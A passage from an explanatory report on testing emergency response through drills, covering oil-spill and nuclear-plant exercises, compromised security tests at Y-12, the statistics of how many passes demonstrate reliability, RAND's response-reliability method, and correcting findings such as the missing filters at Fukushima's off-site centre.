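EPA runs similar exercises onshore. They apply to sites such as fuel depots and power plants that store more than a million gallons of oil and could harm a sensitive environment, according to the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell's *Preparing for an Unannounced Facility Response Plan Exercise*. EPA's *Contingency Planning* explains that the agency's Midwestern office chose exercises over site inspections because inspections did not test response times. Older EPA slides describe exercises of up to four hours with a spill of no more than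 2,100 gallons. According to the slides, companies may or may not receive a notice of "Intent to Exercise", so some exercises that were called unannounced came with advance notice.

According to the slides, EPA also limits the exercises to 10% of plan holders in each region per year. At that rate, if EPA chose sites evenly, a site would have one every ten years on average. EPA's *2023 Emergency Management Accomplishments Report* (2023) lists 47 on-site exercises through August of that year, compared with 175 inspections of response plans.

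Offshore, BSEE ran 28 exercises in 2018 and 2019, 11 of them full-scale. Several of the faults it found would have been hard to find by reviewing written plans. Some response team members let the call-out go to voicemail because they thought the unfamiliar number was spam. At one deployment, the water was unexpectedly shallow for the equipment in the plan. In another exercise, a simulated power cut prevented the operator from using its underwater robot to work the blowout preventer, the valves that seal a well. BSEE also recommended proper training for the people who deploy equipment stored on platforms.

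Regulators can fail these exercises too. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *BSEE Has Opportunities To Help Industry Improve Oil Spill Preparedness* (2018) describes two exercises in the Gulf of Mexico in which companies reported the imaginary spill to BSEE's office. In one, their calls went to voicemail and nobody responded for 30 minutes, and in the other, nobody called back. The Inspector General also found that BSEE tested operators in the Gulf only about once every five years. Five of ten operators that had been through an exercise since 2014 had no after-action report (the written record of what an exercise showed and what needs correcting) in their files.

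The published record does not show how often companies fail. The Coast Guard reports completed exercises to its parent department as a performance measure, and in 2017 and 2018 it also reported successful ones, but the orders that set the quotas give no failure rate. BSEE's summary lists successes and lessons but not the number of passes. Both exercises at Baton Rouge ended in failure, but two are too few to establish a rate, and the officer does not explain how his unit chose the sites. A terminal manager therefore can't tell how unusual it is to pass.

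West Coast states run their own drills, with varying consequences. In one programme listed in the Oil Spill Task Force's *2025 Drills High Level Summary Table* (2026), a company must achieve every objective to pass certain drills. In another, the state can order extra exercises or plan changes after a poor performance and, in extreme cases, move to revoke the plan.

### The Upper Delaware exercise

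A planned exercise can also expose a serious gap. On 3 and 4 October 2023, more than a dozen federal, state and local agencies met at Milford Beach, on the Pennsylvania side of the upper Delaware River. In the scenario, a train carrying crude oil and chlorinated solvents had derailed. The organisers used rubber ducks to represent the oil in the river, and the responders had to catch all of them and set up air monitors.

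In a hazmat drill on the upper Delaware River, the Coast Guard deployed its booms, but EPA's emergency contractor, Environmental Restoration, could not. According to Delaware Currents' *Upper Delaware River hazmat drill reveals shortcomings in responses* (2024), which draws on public records, the after-action report attributed the failure to the contractor's experience, equipment and technique, and found that its crew had not made the necessary adjustments. Myles Bartos, the EPA coordinator who helped organise the exercise, told participants two days later that there was a "Grand Canyon-sized gap" between the two. The news outlet could not reach the contractor's representatives for comment.

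If only one crew had been on the river, people could have blamed its failure on the current. That excuse was much weaker because the Coast Guard managed the same task at the same exercise. Other organisers could also ask two responders to do the same job, although the comparison is fair only if both get similar stretches of water.

Bartos wrote that weaknesses in the exercise's own design had caused confusion over roles, and participants had less time for the response because they spent so long sorting out communications. Some did not follow the chain of command when trying to get the spill's coordinates. The after-action report also called for the National Park Service, which manages parts of the river, to have a clearer plan for sensitive areas, so that its staff would not have to debate the risks to wildlife while oil was spreading.

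The final version of the report appeared in July 2024, nine months after the exercise. It recommended more drills for the contractor, including unannounced ones, and concluded, "Overall, the exercise was a success." The exercise did succeed as a test, because it found something important, but someone who read only that conclusion could believe that the river had a working boom contractor. Organisers can avoid this ambiguity by judging the exercise and each response task separately.

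### The two-yearly exercise around nuclear plants

In an accident at an American nuclear power plant, state and county officials would decide whether to evacuate nearby residents, and local police, bus drivers and hospitals would carry out much of the response. Every two years, these organisations and the plant hold a joint exercise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges the plant's staff, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judges the outside organisations. Under an agreement between the two agencies, reproduced by CustomsMobile, FEMA gives the NRC its findings on the outside organisations' plans, based where appropriate on the results of joint exercises.

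FEMA grades specific abilities in six broad areas, including managing the emergency, deciding how to protect the public and carrying out those decisions. *Radiological Emergency Preparedness*, a FEMA notice in the Federal Register, replaced the 34 objectives of a 1991 manual with these areas. FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness (REP) Assessment Areas, Sub-elements, and Demonstration Criteria* explains that each area has sub-elements, and each sub-element has criteria that set a standard for one function, such as estimating radiation doses or alerting the public. Evaluators watch the responders and compare what they do with the criteria.

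The most serious result is a "Level 1 Finding", a fault that could by itself put the protection of the public in doubt. Evaluators record less serious faults at a lower level. FEMA's *2023 RPM Change Summary* (2023) clarified the wording on Level 1 Findings in the programme's manual.

A notice in the Federal Register (1998) stated that FEMA's confirmation of preparedness at each site rested primarily on the joint exercise. The programme's *Frequently Asked Questions* rule out a tabletop exercise as a substitute. FEMA's *2021 Annual Report Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program* also lists plan reviews, annual letters of certification and "out-of-sequence" drills, in which responders demonstrate a task separately from the main exercise. In a medical drill, for example, they take a patient from the emergency zone around the plant to a designated hospital at least five, and preferably ten,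 miles outside the zone.

An outside evaluator therefore watches public responders do their part and can find them inadequate. The federal rules for chemical sites do not require anyone to do this.

Graded exercises give everyone plenty of time to prepare, which is a weakness. The Federal Radiological Monitoring and Assessment Center (FRMAC), a federal team that helps states measure contamination, says it prefers to hear from planners 18 months to two years before a graded exercise. The key to its 2026 calendar includes a code for "Dress Rehearsal" (FRMAC, 2026). The graded exercise then shows roughly the best that these responders can do, which may be much better than what they would manage at 3 am on a Sunday. Still, a fixed date is hard to avoid with so many organisations involved, and rehearsal is a good way to learn.

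Drills may soon matter more. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed making performance-based emergency planning available to all types of reactor. If plants have to demonstrate results instead of following detailed rules, people living nearby will depend more on how demanding those demonstrations are.

### How drills are spoiled

Y-12, which makes nuclear weapons parts and stores enriched uranium, tested its guards with four mock attacks on 26 June 2003. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them. The guards won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General found that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did, but the office concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable. Without the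 predictions, the site might have accepted the four wins as evidence that its guards were ready.

The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s:

- Managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, and whether to expect a diversion.
- They replaced scheduled guards with better prepared ones, and kept six or seven extra guards armed and ready.
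- Someone parked trucks where defenders could use them as barricades.
- Guards disabled the sensors that registered simulated hits by removing the batteries or covering the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to support them, and two employees whom witnesses had named denied leaking anything. They said training focused on the plant's most vulnerable places, which the tests also targeted, so a guard might wrongly conclude that someone had leaked the test plans. That could explain why guards had trained at the right building, but not why there was mud on a sensor.

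The guard contractor said it had already dealt with the extra guards by taking a "snapshot" of where everyone was at a given moment and starting the exercise with those people in those places. An oil terminal or a fire service could do the same. However, the contractor's staff had helped plan the tests they then took, and the company's fee depended partly on meeting the department's rules. The inspectors recommended stronger barriers between the planners and the guards.

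Nine years later, it happened again with a written test. After a serious security breach at Y-12 in July 2012, the Department of Energy sent inspectors. Late on 29 August, one of them found a copy of the next day's test in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that the questions and answers had reached numerous guards and their supervisors. The department had sent the test to the plant's operator to check its accuracy, and the operator had forwarded it to the guard company, where officers passed it round as a training aid. They all said they had not meant to cheat. The inspectors had no direct evidence that anyone had intended to cheat, but they doubted the explanation.

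Federal officials at the site often did not know enough about the guards' work to check the test questions, so the department shared the test with people who did. Any small regulator or town fire service that tries to test a complicated plant will have the same problem. One solution is to use a few plant experts who will not take part in the drill and who agree in writing to keep the details secret, while an outsider chooses the shift and the hour.

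The NRC has led mock attacks on nuclear power plants since 1991. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plant operators will take over the exercises by 2028, while the NRC will observe and still choose the target. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argues that operators know their plants better and will make the scenarios more realistic. The NRC will also stop labelling results "effective" or "ineffective", which Groom expects to end a win-or-lose mentality and help both sides learn.

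He has a point about the labels, because people have less reason to cheat when less depends on the result. But a drill that nobody can fail is of little use to the people it should protect, so the NRC could drop the labels and still record whether the attackers reached the target. Y-12 is also a warning about letting the organisation under test run the exercise, although the NRC chooses the target, which should prevent the worst of what the guards there described.

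Most spoiled drills probably involve less effort than this. A contractor that expects an exercise on Tuesday can leave its boat trailer beside the ramp on Monday night. A training officer can pick the shift that needs the practice least, and a crew that has rehearsed the same script for years no longer notices that the script skips the locked gate. These people may think they are helping, but the result can be worse than having no drill, because the site now has a record of success. The Center for Public Integrity's *More fudging on Energy Department guard force tests* reports that after tests of a small unit that guards senior Energy Department officials turned out to be compromised in 2011 and 2012, the department's inspector general concluded that it did not know what the unit could do in an emergency.

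### When to give notice

An unannounced drill is the only practical way to test some things. BSEE would probably not have learned about the calls that went to voicemail if the teams had been expecting them. Teams that don't know the date also find it much harder to bring in their best crew or move equipment closer. If the hour is chosen at random, the drill will sometimes fall on the thinly staffed night shift that an organiser would rather avoid.

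However, surprise limits the size of the test. Nobody can call out a dozen agencies for two days without warning them, so unannounced oil-spill exercises mostly involve small spills and a few hours' work. No-notice drills may also be more dangerous, because people hurry and some may believe the emergency is real. They can also damage goodwill, which a site that depends on volunteers needs. Some people will reasonably complain that a surprise drill is unfair to a team that is still learning.

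It therefore makes sense to announce the first drills and give less notice as the team improves. If a contractor can't deploy its boom on an agreed date, as happened on the Delaware, an announced drill is enough to show that it needs training. Once it succeeds, the site should choose the day without telling it. For a drill that sends a crew out, the organisers can announce the month but not the day, so that the fire chief can arrange cover. A call-out drill rarely needs notice because it takes only a few minutes of each person's time.

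### A drill for the chemical works

The outside team at the invented chemical works needs 55 minutes and the site has only 30, so paying for a drill to confirm the failure would be a waste. Now suppose the site trains its own team and puts protective suits near the valve, which should cut the time to 22 minutes, and keeps the outside team as a backup. The drill should then test both teams.

| Item | Design |
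|---|---|
| Claims | The site's team closes the valve within 30 minutes of the start of the leak. The outside team could do so within 55 minutes if the site's team failed. |
| Scenario | A pipe leaks toxic gas with the wind towards the houses. The engineer who knows the pipework best is away. |
| Notice | Both teams know the month. An organiser from outside the site draws the day and hour by lot, with nights and weekends included, and tells only the dispatch supervisor and one site manager who will not take part. |
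| Before the start | The organiser copies the duty roster, notes where the suits and vehicles are, and writes down the expected times. Nobody may add people or move equipment after that. |
| Start | An observer applies test gas to the detector, and the clock starts. |
| What is real | The calls, the turnout, the drive at normal speed, the gate, the briefing, the suits and the walk to the valve. |
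| What is simulated | The gas. Each team turns a practice valve as stiff as the real one, mounted beside it. |
| Observers | Three people from another company, in marked vests, at the control room, the gate and the valve. |
| Expected minutes, site's team | Alarm confirmed 4, team alerted 5, team gathered 10, valve closed 22. |
| Expected minutes, outside team | Call made 7, team leaves 15, arrives at the gate 29, finishes the briefing 35, closes the valve 55. It carries on even if the site's team has succeeded. |
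| Pass | The site's team finishes by minute 30 and the outside team by minute 55, both with full protection. The observers record a separate result for each. |
| Stop | Anyone gives the agreed phrase for a real emergency, the outside team gets a real call, or someone reaches the limit for heat or air supply. |
| Cover | A neighbouring team covers the town, and an operator who is not in the drill watches the plant. |
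| Straight afterwards | The observers hand in their times before anyone discusses them. |

If the outside team agrees only to drive to the gate, the site should accept, because that would still test the call, the turnout and the route. But the timing would stop at about minute 29, and the site would still be guessing about the last 26 minutes of the outside team's response.

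## What a drill result does and does not show

Suppose the invented chemical works holds its drill and the site's team closes the valve in 24 minutes, inside the 30 allowed. The manager now knows that the team could do it on that day. The manager would have learned more from a time of 40 minutes, because a single failure disproves the plan's claim that the team will always close the valve in time. A single pass isn't proof of that claim, since even a team that fails half the time has an even chance of passing any one drill.

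Suppose that before the drill the manager thinks there is a 90% chance that the team is good and a 10% chance that it is poor. A good team would fail 5% of drills, and a poor team would fail 60%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a pass raises the manager's confidence that the team is good from 90% to about 96%, and a failure lowers it to about 43%.

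An easy drill provides even less evidence. If the poor team would pass it nine times out of ten, a pass raises the manager's confidence only from 90% to 90.5%.

A single failed drill doesn't show how often a team fails, since even a good team fails sometimes. But the failure usually has a cause that someone can look for, such as a flat battery or a missing key.

### How many passes it takes

Let p be the probability that the response fails in any one drill. The chance of a pass is then 1 − p, and the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which an unbroken run of passes would have only a 5% chance of happening:

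(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three passes, 0.05^(1/3) is about 0.37, so the limit is 63%. A team that fails 63% of its drills would still pass three in a row about once in 20 attempts. The 63% is not an estimate of the team's failure rate, which may be close to zero, but three passes are too few to rule out a very high rate.

| Passes in a row, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
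|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

*Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (Joshi, 2023) expresses the same formula in terms of success. To show 95% reliability with 95% confidence, a site needs 59 straight passes. Exercises around American nuclear plants take place every two years, so 59 passes would take 118 years.

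If one drill fails, the site needs 93 drills instead of 59 to support the same claim. In Joshi's table, ten drills support a claim of 74% reliability if none fail, but only 61% if one does.

Nobody thinks a professional crew fails 63% of the time, but that confidence comes from evidence other than the three drills, such as the fires the crew puts out every week. It helps to identify that evidence and check whether it covers the task in the plan, such as dealing with chlorine.

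### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The formula applies only if the team stays the same from one drill to the next, the drills resemble real emergencies, and one result does not affect or predict another. Emergency drills tend to violate all three conditions.

If exercises are held every two years, and turnover is the 15% a year assumed earlier, only about 5% of the people at the first exercise will still be there for the tenth, 18 years later. Ten passes would come from several different teams. Because of this turnover and fading skills, a site could reasonably ignore results more than three years old. The table shows how that cutoff changes the evidence, assuming that every drill is a pass.

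| How often the site drills | Time needed for 59 passes | Passes in the last three years | Upper limit on the failure rate from those passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two years | 118 years | 1 or 2 | 78% at best |
| Every year | 59 years | 3 | 63% |
| Every quarter | Almost 15 years | 12 | 22% |
| Every month | Almost 5 years | 36 | 8% |
| Every week | About 14 months | 156 | 2% |

A site that drills the whole response once a year can never show much about its current readiness by counting passes, however many years it continues, because old results become outdated as fast as it adds new ones.

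Announced dates cause a different error. Suppose a team succeeds 99% of the time on an announced weekday and 60% of the time at night or on a weekend. It has about a 90% chance of passing ten announced drills in a row. But a 40-hour working week is only 24% of all hours, so if emergencies are equally likely at any hour, the team would fail in about 31% of them. The upper limit of 26% on the failure rate after ten passes would be valid for announced weekday drills but too low for emergencies. More passes of the same kind would lower the limit and increase the error.

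Drill results can also be correlated. If the same supervisor leads all ten drills, every result partly reflects that person's ability. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied this problem in safety-critical software, where failures often cluster because a program receives several difficult inputs in a row. They found that assuming independent results is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes a safety claim too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, a series of tests with no failures gives less confidence than one with a few.

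A long run of passes may mean that the system is very reliable, or that the results depend on one another and the later passes add little evidence. The paper's figures are for software and don't carry over to emergency teams, but the same doubt applies. If a site has passed 30 drills in a row, somebody should check whether it was repeating the same drill.

### Six good steps can make a poor chain

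The response at the chemical works has six steps, from detection to set-up and entry. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the whole response succeeds about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). For the whole response to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.1% of the time.

The steps may not fail independently, for the same reasons that they may slow down together. If each of six steps works 95% of the time, the whole response works between 70% and 95% of the time, depending on how the failures overlap. It works 70% of the time if no two steps ever fail in the same response, and 95% if all six always fail together.

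A backup team helps less if it depends on the same step as the first team. At the chemical works, the site's team and the outside team both wait for the same gas alarm. If that alarm works 95% of the time, the two teams together can respond at most 95% of the time, however good they are.

Testing the steps of the chain separately can also make up for the shortage of data. A site can't hold 59 full exercises in a few years, but it can test the alarm every week and practise the call, the gate and the suits every month. Suppose each of the six steps passes 59 tests without a failure. If the steps are independent, the chance of all those passes is the product of the six steps' reliabilities, raised to the power of 59. That product is the reliability of the whole chain, so the result is the same as the chance of passing 59 full exercises. The tests of single steps therefore support the same claim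 of 95% for the whole response.

When a site tests some steps more often than others, the limit for the whole chain is no better than the limit for the step with the fewest tests. If the alarm has passed 200 tests but the outside team has put on its suits only three times, the upper limit on the failure rate of the whole response is still 63%, and another hundred alarm tests would not change that. The step that depends on outsiders is usually the hardest to arrange and therefore the least tested, so an extra drill is most useful there.

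Tests of single steps also miss faults between the steps, such as the locked gate described earlier. Jackson and McKay (2011), in *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, give the same warning about drills of isolated functions. Small delays can also add up, so the total can exceed 30 minutes even when every step finishes within its own limit. A site therefore needs occasional full exercises. One or two full exercises will not establish a success rate, and the organisers shouldn't present them as if they did.

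Recording how long each drill takes gives more information than recording only whether the team passed. If the limit is 30 minutes, a team that finishes five drills in 20 to 24 minutes and a team that finishes five in 26 to 29 both pass every time, but the second team has little margin. However, drill times don't help predict failures such as a truck not starting.

### RAND's attempt to measure response reliability

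Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied how emergency responses can fail. In *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*, Jackson (2008) argued that counting plans, supplies and trained staff shows only the most that a response could achieve. He gave the example of a plan to evacuate a small apartment building by bus before a hurricane. If the plan relies on one bus with a 20% chance of breaking down and there is no spare, it is at most 80% reliable, however many seats the bus has. With four buses, losing one removes a quarter of the capacity and slows the evacuation, which may be tolerable if everyone still gets out before the hurricane arrives.

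Jackson, Faith and Willis (2010), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations*, turned this idea into a method with four steps, which they adapted from engineering:

1. Map the response, showing each function and what it depends on.
2. List the failure modes, meaning the particular ways in which each function can break down.
3. Estimate how likely each failure mode is.
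4. Judge how much damage each would do, separating failures that stop the response from those that only weaken it.

Response reliability is the probability that a response will deliver at least a given level of capability at a future incident. It is a curve rather than a single number, because a response that can cope with ten casualties may fail with a thousand. Jackson and McKay give the example of an aid operation designed to feed 1,000 people for a week. If only coordination breaks down, it might feed 900, and if several things fail at once, perhaps 600. A computer can simulate many such incidents with random failures and count how often the operation feeds enough people.

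In very small incidents, fragile and robust response systems are almost equally reliable because both have plenty of spare capacity, so a small drill can't distinguish between them. If an oil company passes an exercise with a small simulated spill, that is useful evidence about how it would handle small spills, but its reliability in a large spill could still be high or low.

Jackson and colleagues then tried the method on a chlorine release. Their map has more loops than the chain above. Commanders need information from the scene to make decisions, tired responders make worse decisions, and keeping responders safe depends on knowing what is happening at the scene. Communications failures and shortages of people and equipment could affect more parts of the response than most other failures.

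To find out what goes wrong, the RAND team collected 160 after-action reports and similar documents and analysed 70 of them, covering 65 responses. All but two of the reports described real incidents. Two researchers marked each failure they found, using a list of more than 250 types. They recorded 1,213 failures, of which only 60 were near misses or potential problems.

| Part of the response | Share of failures, all incidents | Share of failures, hazardous-materials incidents |
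|---|---|---|
| Setting up and running the emergency operations centre | 17.8% | 13.4% |
| Communications | 15.2% | 7.8% |
| Assigning tasks at the scene | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| Responders' safety and health | 7.2% | 11.0% |
| Medical treatment and transport | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The most common single failure was that people or equipment reached the incident without the necessary training or gear (56 cases). It was also the most common in the 37 hazardous-materials incidents. The next most common across all incidents were poor training in emergency operations centre procedures (45 cases) and faulty communications hardware or software (40 cases).

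These figures are a rough guide to what to test, but they are not failure rates. The reports were a convenience sample, and they vary widely in how many failures they list. A 58-page report on Seattle's response to an earthquake in 2001 yielded 213 failures, more than a sixth of the total, while an 80-page CSB report on a chemical explosion yielded one. The CSB was mostly interested in what the plant had done wrong. Medical treatment may look reliable in the table because it usually went well, or because few report writers examined it.

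The coding was uncertain too. The two researchers marked the same 18 pages to check whether they agreed, and initially they agreed poorly. They settled on common rules, then worked on separate documents without checking their agreement again.

The most serious gap was in the fourth step. Most reports did not record what difference a failure had made, so Jackson and colleagues could not draw a reliability curve for the chlorine response. The method worked in full only on a simple invented example. It seems ready to use for finding weak points, and a site could go through the first two steps with its fire service in an afternoon. But in 2010 the data needed to put a number on readiness were still missing.

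Exercises could provide some evidence about readiness if the organisers are clear about what each kind can show. Jackson and McKay treat one exercise as essentially one observation, so they would pool results from a whole programme of exercises and from real incidents. If the organisers announce halfway through that the radios have failed, they learn how well people cope without radios, but nothing about how often radios fail. An exercise that pushes a team past its planned capacity is good for finding the weakest part of the response, though that part might still hold up well in an ordinary emergency.

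### Whether exercises improve later performance

A drill can be useful in two ways. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident* distinguishes what individuals learn by practising from what organisations learn about gaps in their plans, training and resources. A drill could do one without the other. For example, a crew might improve with practice even if the exercise reveals no gaps. Nor does finding a fault ensure that anyone will fix it.

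The most convincing way to show that exercises improve responses would be to compare many real emergencies handled by teams that had exercised with many handled by teams that had not, but large emergencies are too rare for that. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the United States has spent well over $20 billion since 2002 on preparing for health emergencies, and that there are many anecdotes about better responses but little systematic data for comparing programmes.

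Researchers have mostly studied the exercises themselves. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a 2025 rapid review, covered 15 articles, ten of which each described and evaluated a single exercise. Without a comparison group, researchers can't separate the effect of such an exercise from the effects of other changes. One of the more careful studies, on an online tabletop exercise about emergencies involving children, used independent observers and surveyed participants again after one month and six months, but the later evidence was self-reported.

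Other evaluations also rely heavily on participants' own ratings. In 2024, *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* described tabletop exercises in four countries. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed at the end that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may have been right, but people who have just spent a day with helpful colleagues would probably say this whether or not they were better prepared.

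*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness in Asia, the Middle East and Africa* offers evidence a little closer to real performance. Countries that had held joint exercises said these improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the article links regular exercises to better responses overall. Neither finding shows that exercises caused the better responses. The countries were judging themselves, and a government that exercises regularly may also have more money, better staff or more interest in preparedness.

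Participants rated those exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is the main reason for a site that depends on outside responders to hold a drill. Like the praise, this rating is only an opinion, but it is harder to dismiss because participants had no obvious reason to be harsh on that point.

The evidence is much better for individual skills. In the randomised trial of CPR practice described earlier, hospital staff who practised more often did measurably better a year later. A similar trial should be possible for emergency teams. Researchers could assign some sites at random to quarterly drills and leave others on their usual schedule. After a year, they could give every site the same unannounced test, because real emergencies are too rare to use for the comparison. The trial would be awkward to organise, but researchers would learn more from it than from another round of questionnaires.

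### Are drills just theatre?

Sceptics say that drills mainly reassure people. In their view, participants follow a script on a date they have known for months, everyone does reasonably well, and the organisers report a success. The research on exercises can't refute this, because participants would be expected to give high ratings both to a useful exercise and to one that only reassured them. The tainted tests at Y-12 also support the sceptics, as does the upper Delaware report, which called an exercise a success although the boom contractor had failed.

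Drills keep producing results that embarrass the people who take them, so they are not just for show. RAND reports that in a sample of 19 American local health departments, all but one said they had a system for answering urgent calls about disease at any hour. When researchers tested them, only two consistently met the required standard, so at least 16 departments had claimed a system that did not reliably work. No survey or review of plans would have found the problem, because the departments had already said the system was in place. The sample was not random, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

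Tests revealed boats that could not launch at Baton Rouge and oil-spill teams that let calls go to voicemail. Each test checked a specific claim and could show it to be false. These results don't prove that the organisations performed better afterwards. The evidence that drills can find faults is much stronger than the evidence that they improve later responses.

The sceptics are right about drills that nobody could fail and drills that measure only how participants felt. To judge a programme, an outsider can ask when a team last failed one of its drills. If the team has never failed in, say, 20 drills, it may be excellent, but it would be sensible to have someone else design the next drill before concluding that.

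## Correcting what a drill or inspection finds

A fault is still dangerous after it has been recorded, and the site usually keeps operating while people decide what to do. That decision can take a long time. On the upper Delaware, nine months passed between the failed boom deployment and the final report. A site has to protect people until the fault is corrected, and then check whether the correction worked.

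### From the finding to the proof

Suppose the invented chemical works holds another drill, this time late on a Saturday. Its own team takes 41 minutes to close the valve, although the limit is 30. Only two of the four team members are on shift, and the other two have to drive in from home.

| Step | What happens at the chemical works |
|---|---|
| State the failed task and its consequence | "On Saturday night the team took 41 minutes to close the valve. In a real leak, 4.1 tonnes would have escaped, and the houses are safe only up to three." |
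| Set a compensatory measure the same day | Whenever fewer than four team members are on site, staff keep the amount that the pipe could release below 2.5 tonnes |
| Name an owner and a date | The operations manager, by name, has six weeks |
| Correct the fault | More night operators train for the team, and the roster puts four members on every shift |
| Retest the same task under the same conditions | The site holds another unannounced drill on a weekend night, with whoever is on duty |
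| Close the finding | A manager from another department checks the observers' times, closes the finding and lifts the limit |

A finding should describe what went wrong and leave the remedy for later. "Night staff need more training" mixes the two, so the site could close the finding just by holding a course. The Missouri State Emergency Management Agency's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), a template for exercise reports, also calls for stating the gap without the corrective action.

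A *compensatory measure* is a temporary safeguard or limit on operations that stays in place until the site corrects a known fault in the response. The site can check the measure against the same timetable as the original response. Telling the night shift to be more careful would not shorten the 41 minutes. Calling the outside team sooner would not help either, because the team needs 55 minutes. Reducing the inventory does work, and the paper mill at Longview could have taken the same kind of measure by lowering the level in its tank.

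The measure needs an expiry date too, or people may work around it for years and forget why it exists. Somebody should also check at night that staff are keeping to it.

A retest on a Tuesday morning would prove very little about a fault that appeared on a Saturday night. Even if the retest repeats the original conditions, a team that still often fails can pass once by luck. One pass may be enough when the cause was obvious, such as a missing key. When nobody is sure of the cause, the site should keep the finding open until the team has passed several retests.

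### What the American improvement plan leaves voluntary

Many American exercises follow FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Doctrine* (2020). Under the doctrine, an exercise ends in an after-action report with an improvement plan attached. The evaluators send a draft to the sponsor, who passes it to the participating organisations. Elected or appointed officials, or their deputies, then confirm the findings and decide which ones need action.

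According to a FEMA course page, officials act only on faults that would keep seriously impeding performance if left unresolved. They choose a corrective action for each fault and name the organisation responsible. They usually record these in a table, along with a contact person, a start date and a completion date.

This covers the middle of the procedure fairly well, but the table has no column for a compensatory measure or a retest. An organisation can therefore enter a completion date as soon as the course ends or the new radios arrive. The officials who decide whether a fault needs action may also have to pay for that action.

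Much of the programme is optional. Homeland Security Today quotes a description of it as "flexible, scalable, and adaptable", which is sensible for guidance meant to suit both a village and a state. The Department of Homeland Security's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan*, a form for grant applicants, says that supplying the information is voluntary but that withholding it may delay or prevent funding. This gives a county that wants a federal grant a reason to complete the plan. A chemical works that receives no grants lacks that incentive, but it could still adopt the table and add the two missing columns.

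### Closing a finding without correcting it

A manager can close the finding at the chemical works in an afternoon by changing the plan's limit from 30 minutes to 45. The drill result then matches the plan, but the gas still reaches the houses. Rewriting the plan is sometimes the right correction. At West, for example, a plan to withdraw and evacuate would have been better than any plan to fight the fire. But the new plan still has to protect the people the old one was meant to protect, and someone has to test it.

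A briefing is another quick way to close a finding, but the attendance list proves only that people heard about the fault, not that they can now do the task. An order for equipment proves even less. EPA has spent four years on procurement for its chemical-detecting aircraft, and a finding closed when the order was placed would have looked settled all that time. The finding should stay open, and the compensatory measure in force, until the crew has used the new equipment in a drill.

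Most people who close a finding once a purchase order is issued probably believe they have dealt with the problem. The temptation to do so grows when managers are judged on how many findings remain open, because a purchase order then improves their figures as much as a working pump would. Counting findings as closed only after a successful retest reduces this temptation.

### The missing filters at Fukushima

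If an accident happened at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear power plant, national and local officials were to direct the local response together from an "off-site centre" about five kilometres away. In February 2009, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported that several such centres, including this one, lacked protection against radiation, such as high-performance air filters. The nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, then drew up a policy on keeping the centres airtight and controlling who went in, but it did not install the filters.

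Two years later, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power and three reactors lost their cooling. The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the government inquiry's interim report, gives radiation readings from people who worked at the centre. After an explosion at the plant on 14 March, the dose rate inside the centre rose to as much as 100 microsieverts an hour. By about nine the next morning it was between 100 and 200. At 200, a person receives in five hours the dose that international guidelines allow a member of the public in a year. The staff moved to the prefectural government's offices that day.

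The official responsible gave the inquiry four reasons for not fitting filters:

- The ministry's recommendation had not directly called for them.
- The building's concrete would keep out enough of the radioactive material.
- Ordinary filters cannot remove every radioactive substance.
- A radioactive cloud would pass quickly, so staff could simply turn off the ventilation.

The second reason was partly right, since the dose rate indoors was about a tenth of the rate outside. But the fourth was badly wrong, because the plant kept releasing radioactive material for days. The first reason shows why the wording of a finding matters. If the ministry had written that staff must be able to work in the building throughout a long release, a policy on doors would not have been an adequate answer.

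Filters alone would not have kept the centre working. The earthquake broke the pump that fed its emergency generator, and by noon the next day every communication line except the satellite link had failed. Only one of the six towns due to send staff did so, and food and fuel ran short. The centre's maps covered a radius of 10 kilometres, but the evacuation zone had grown to 20. The designated replacement building was already in use for the earthquake response. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) concluded that planners had not expected an earthquake and a nuclear accident together, and that the centre, though intended for nuclear emergencies, could not cope with high radiation.

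Japanese law now requires the Cabinet to report to parliament every year on what it has done in response to a separate, parliamentary investigation of the accident, according to the Cabinet Office's *FY2019 Summary of Countermeasures*. This makes the recommendations harder to forget. But the Cabinet writes the report itself, so parliament still needs other evidence that the corrections work.

### One police officer in Manchester

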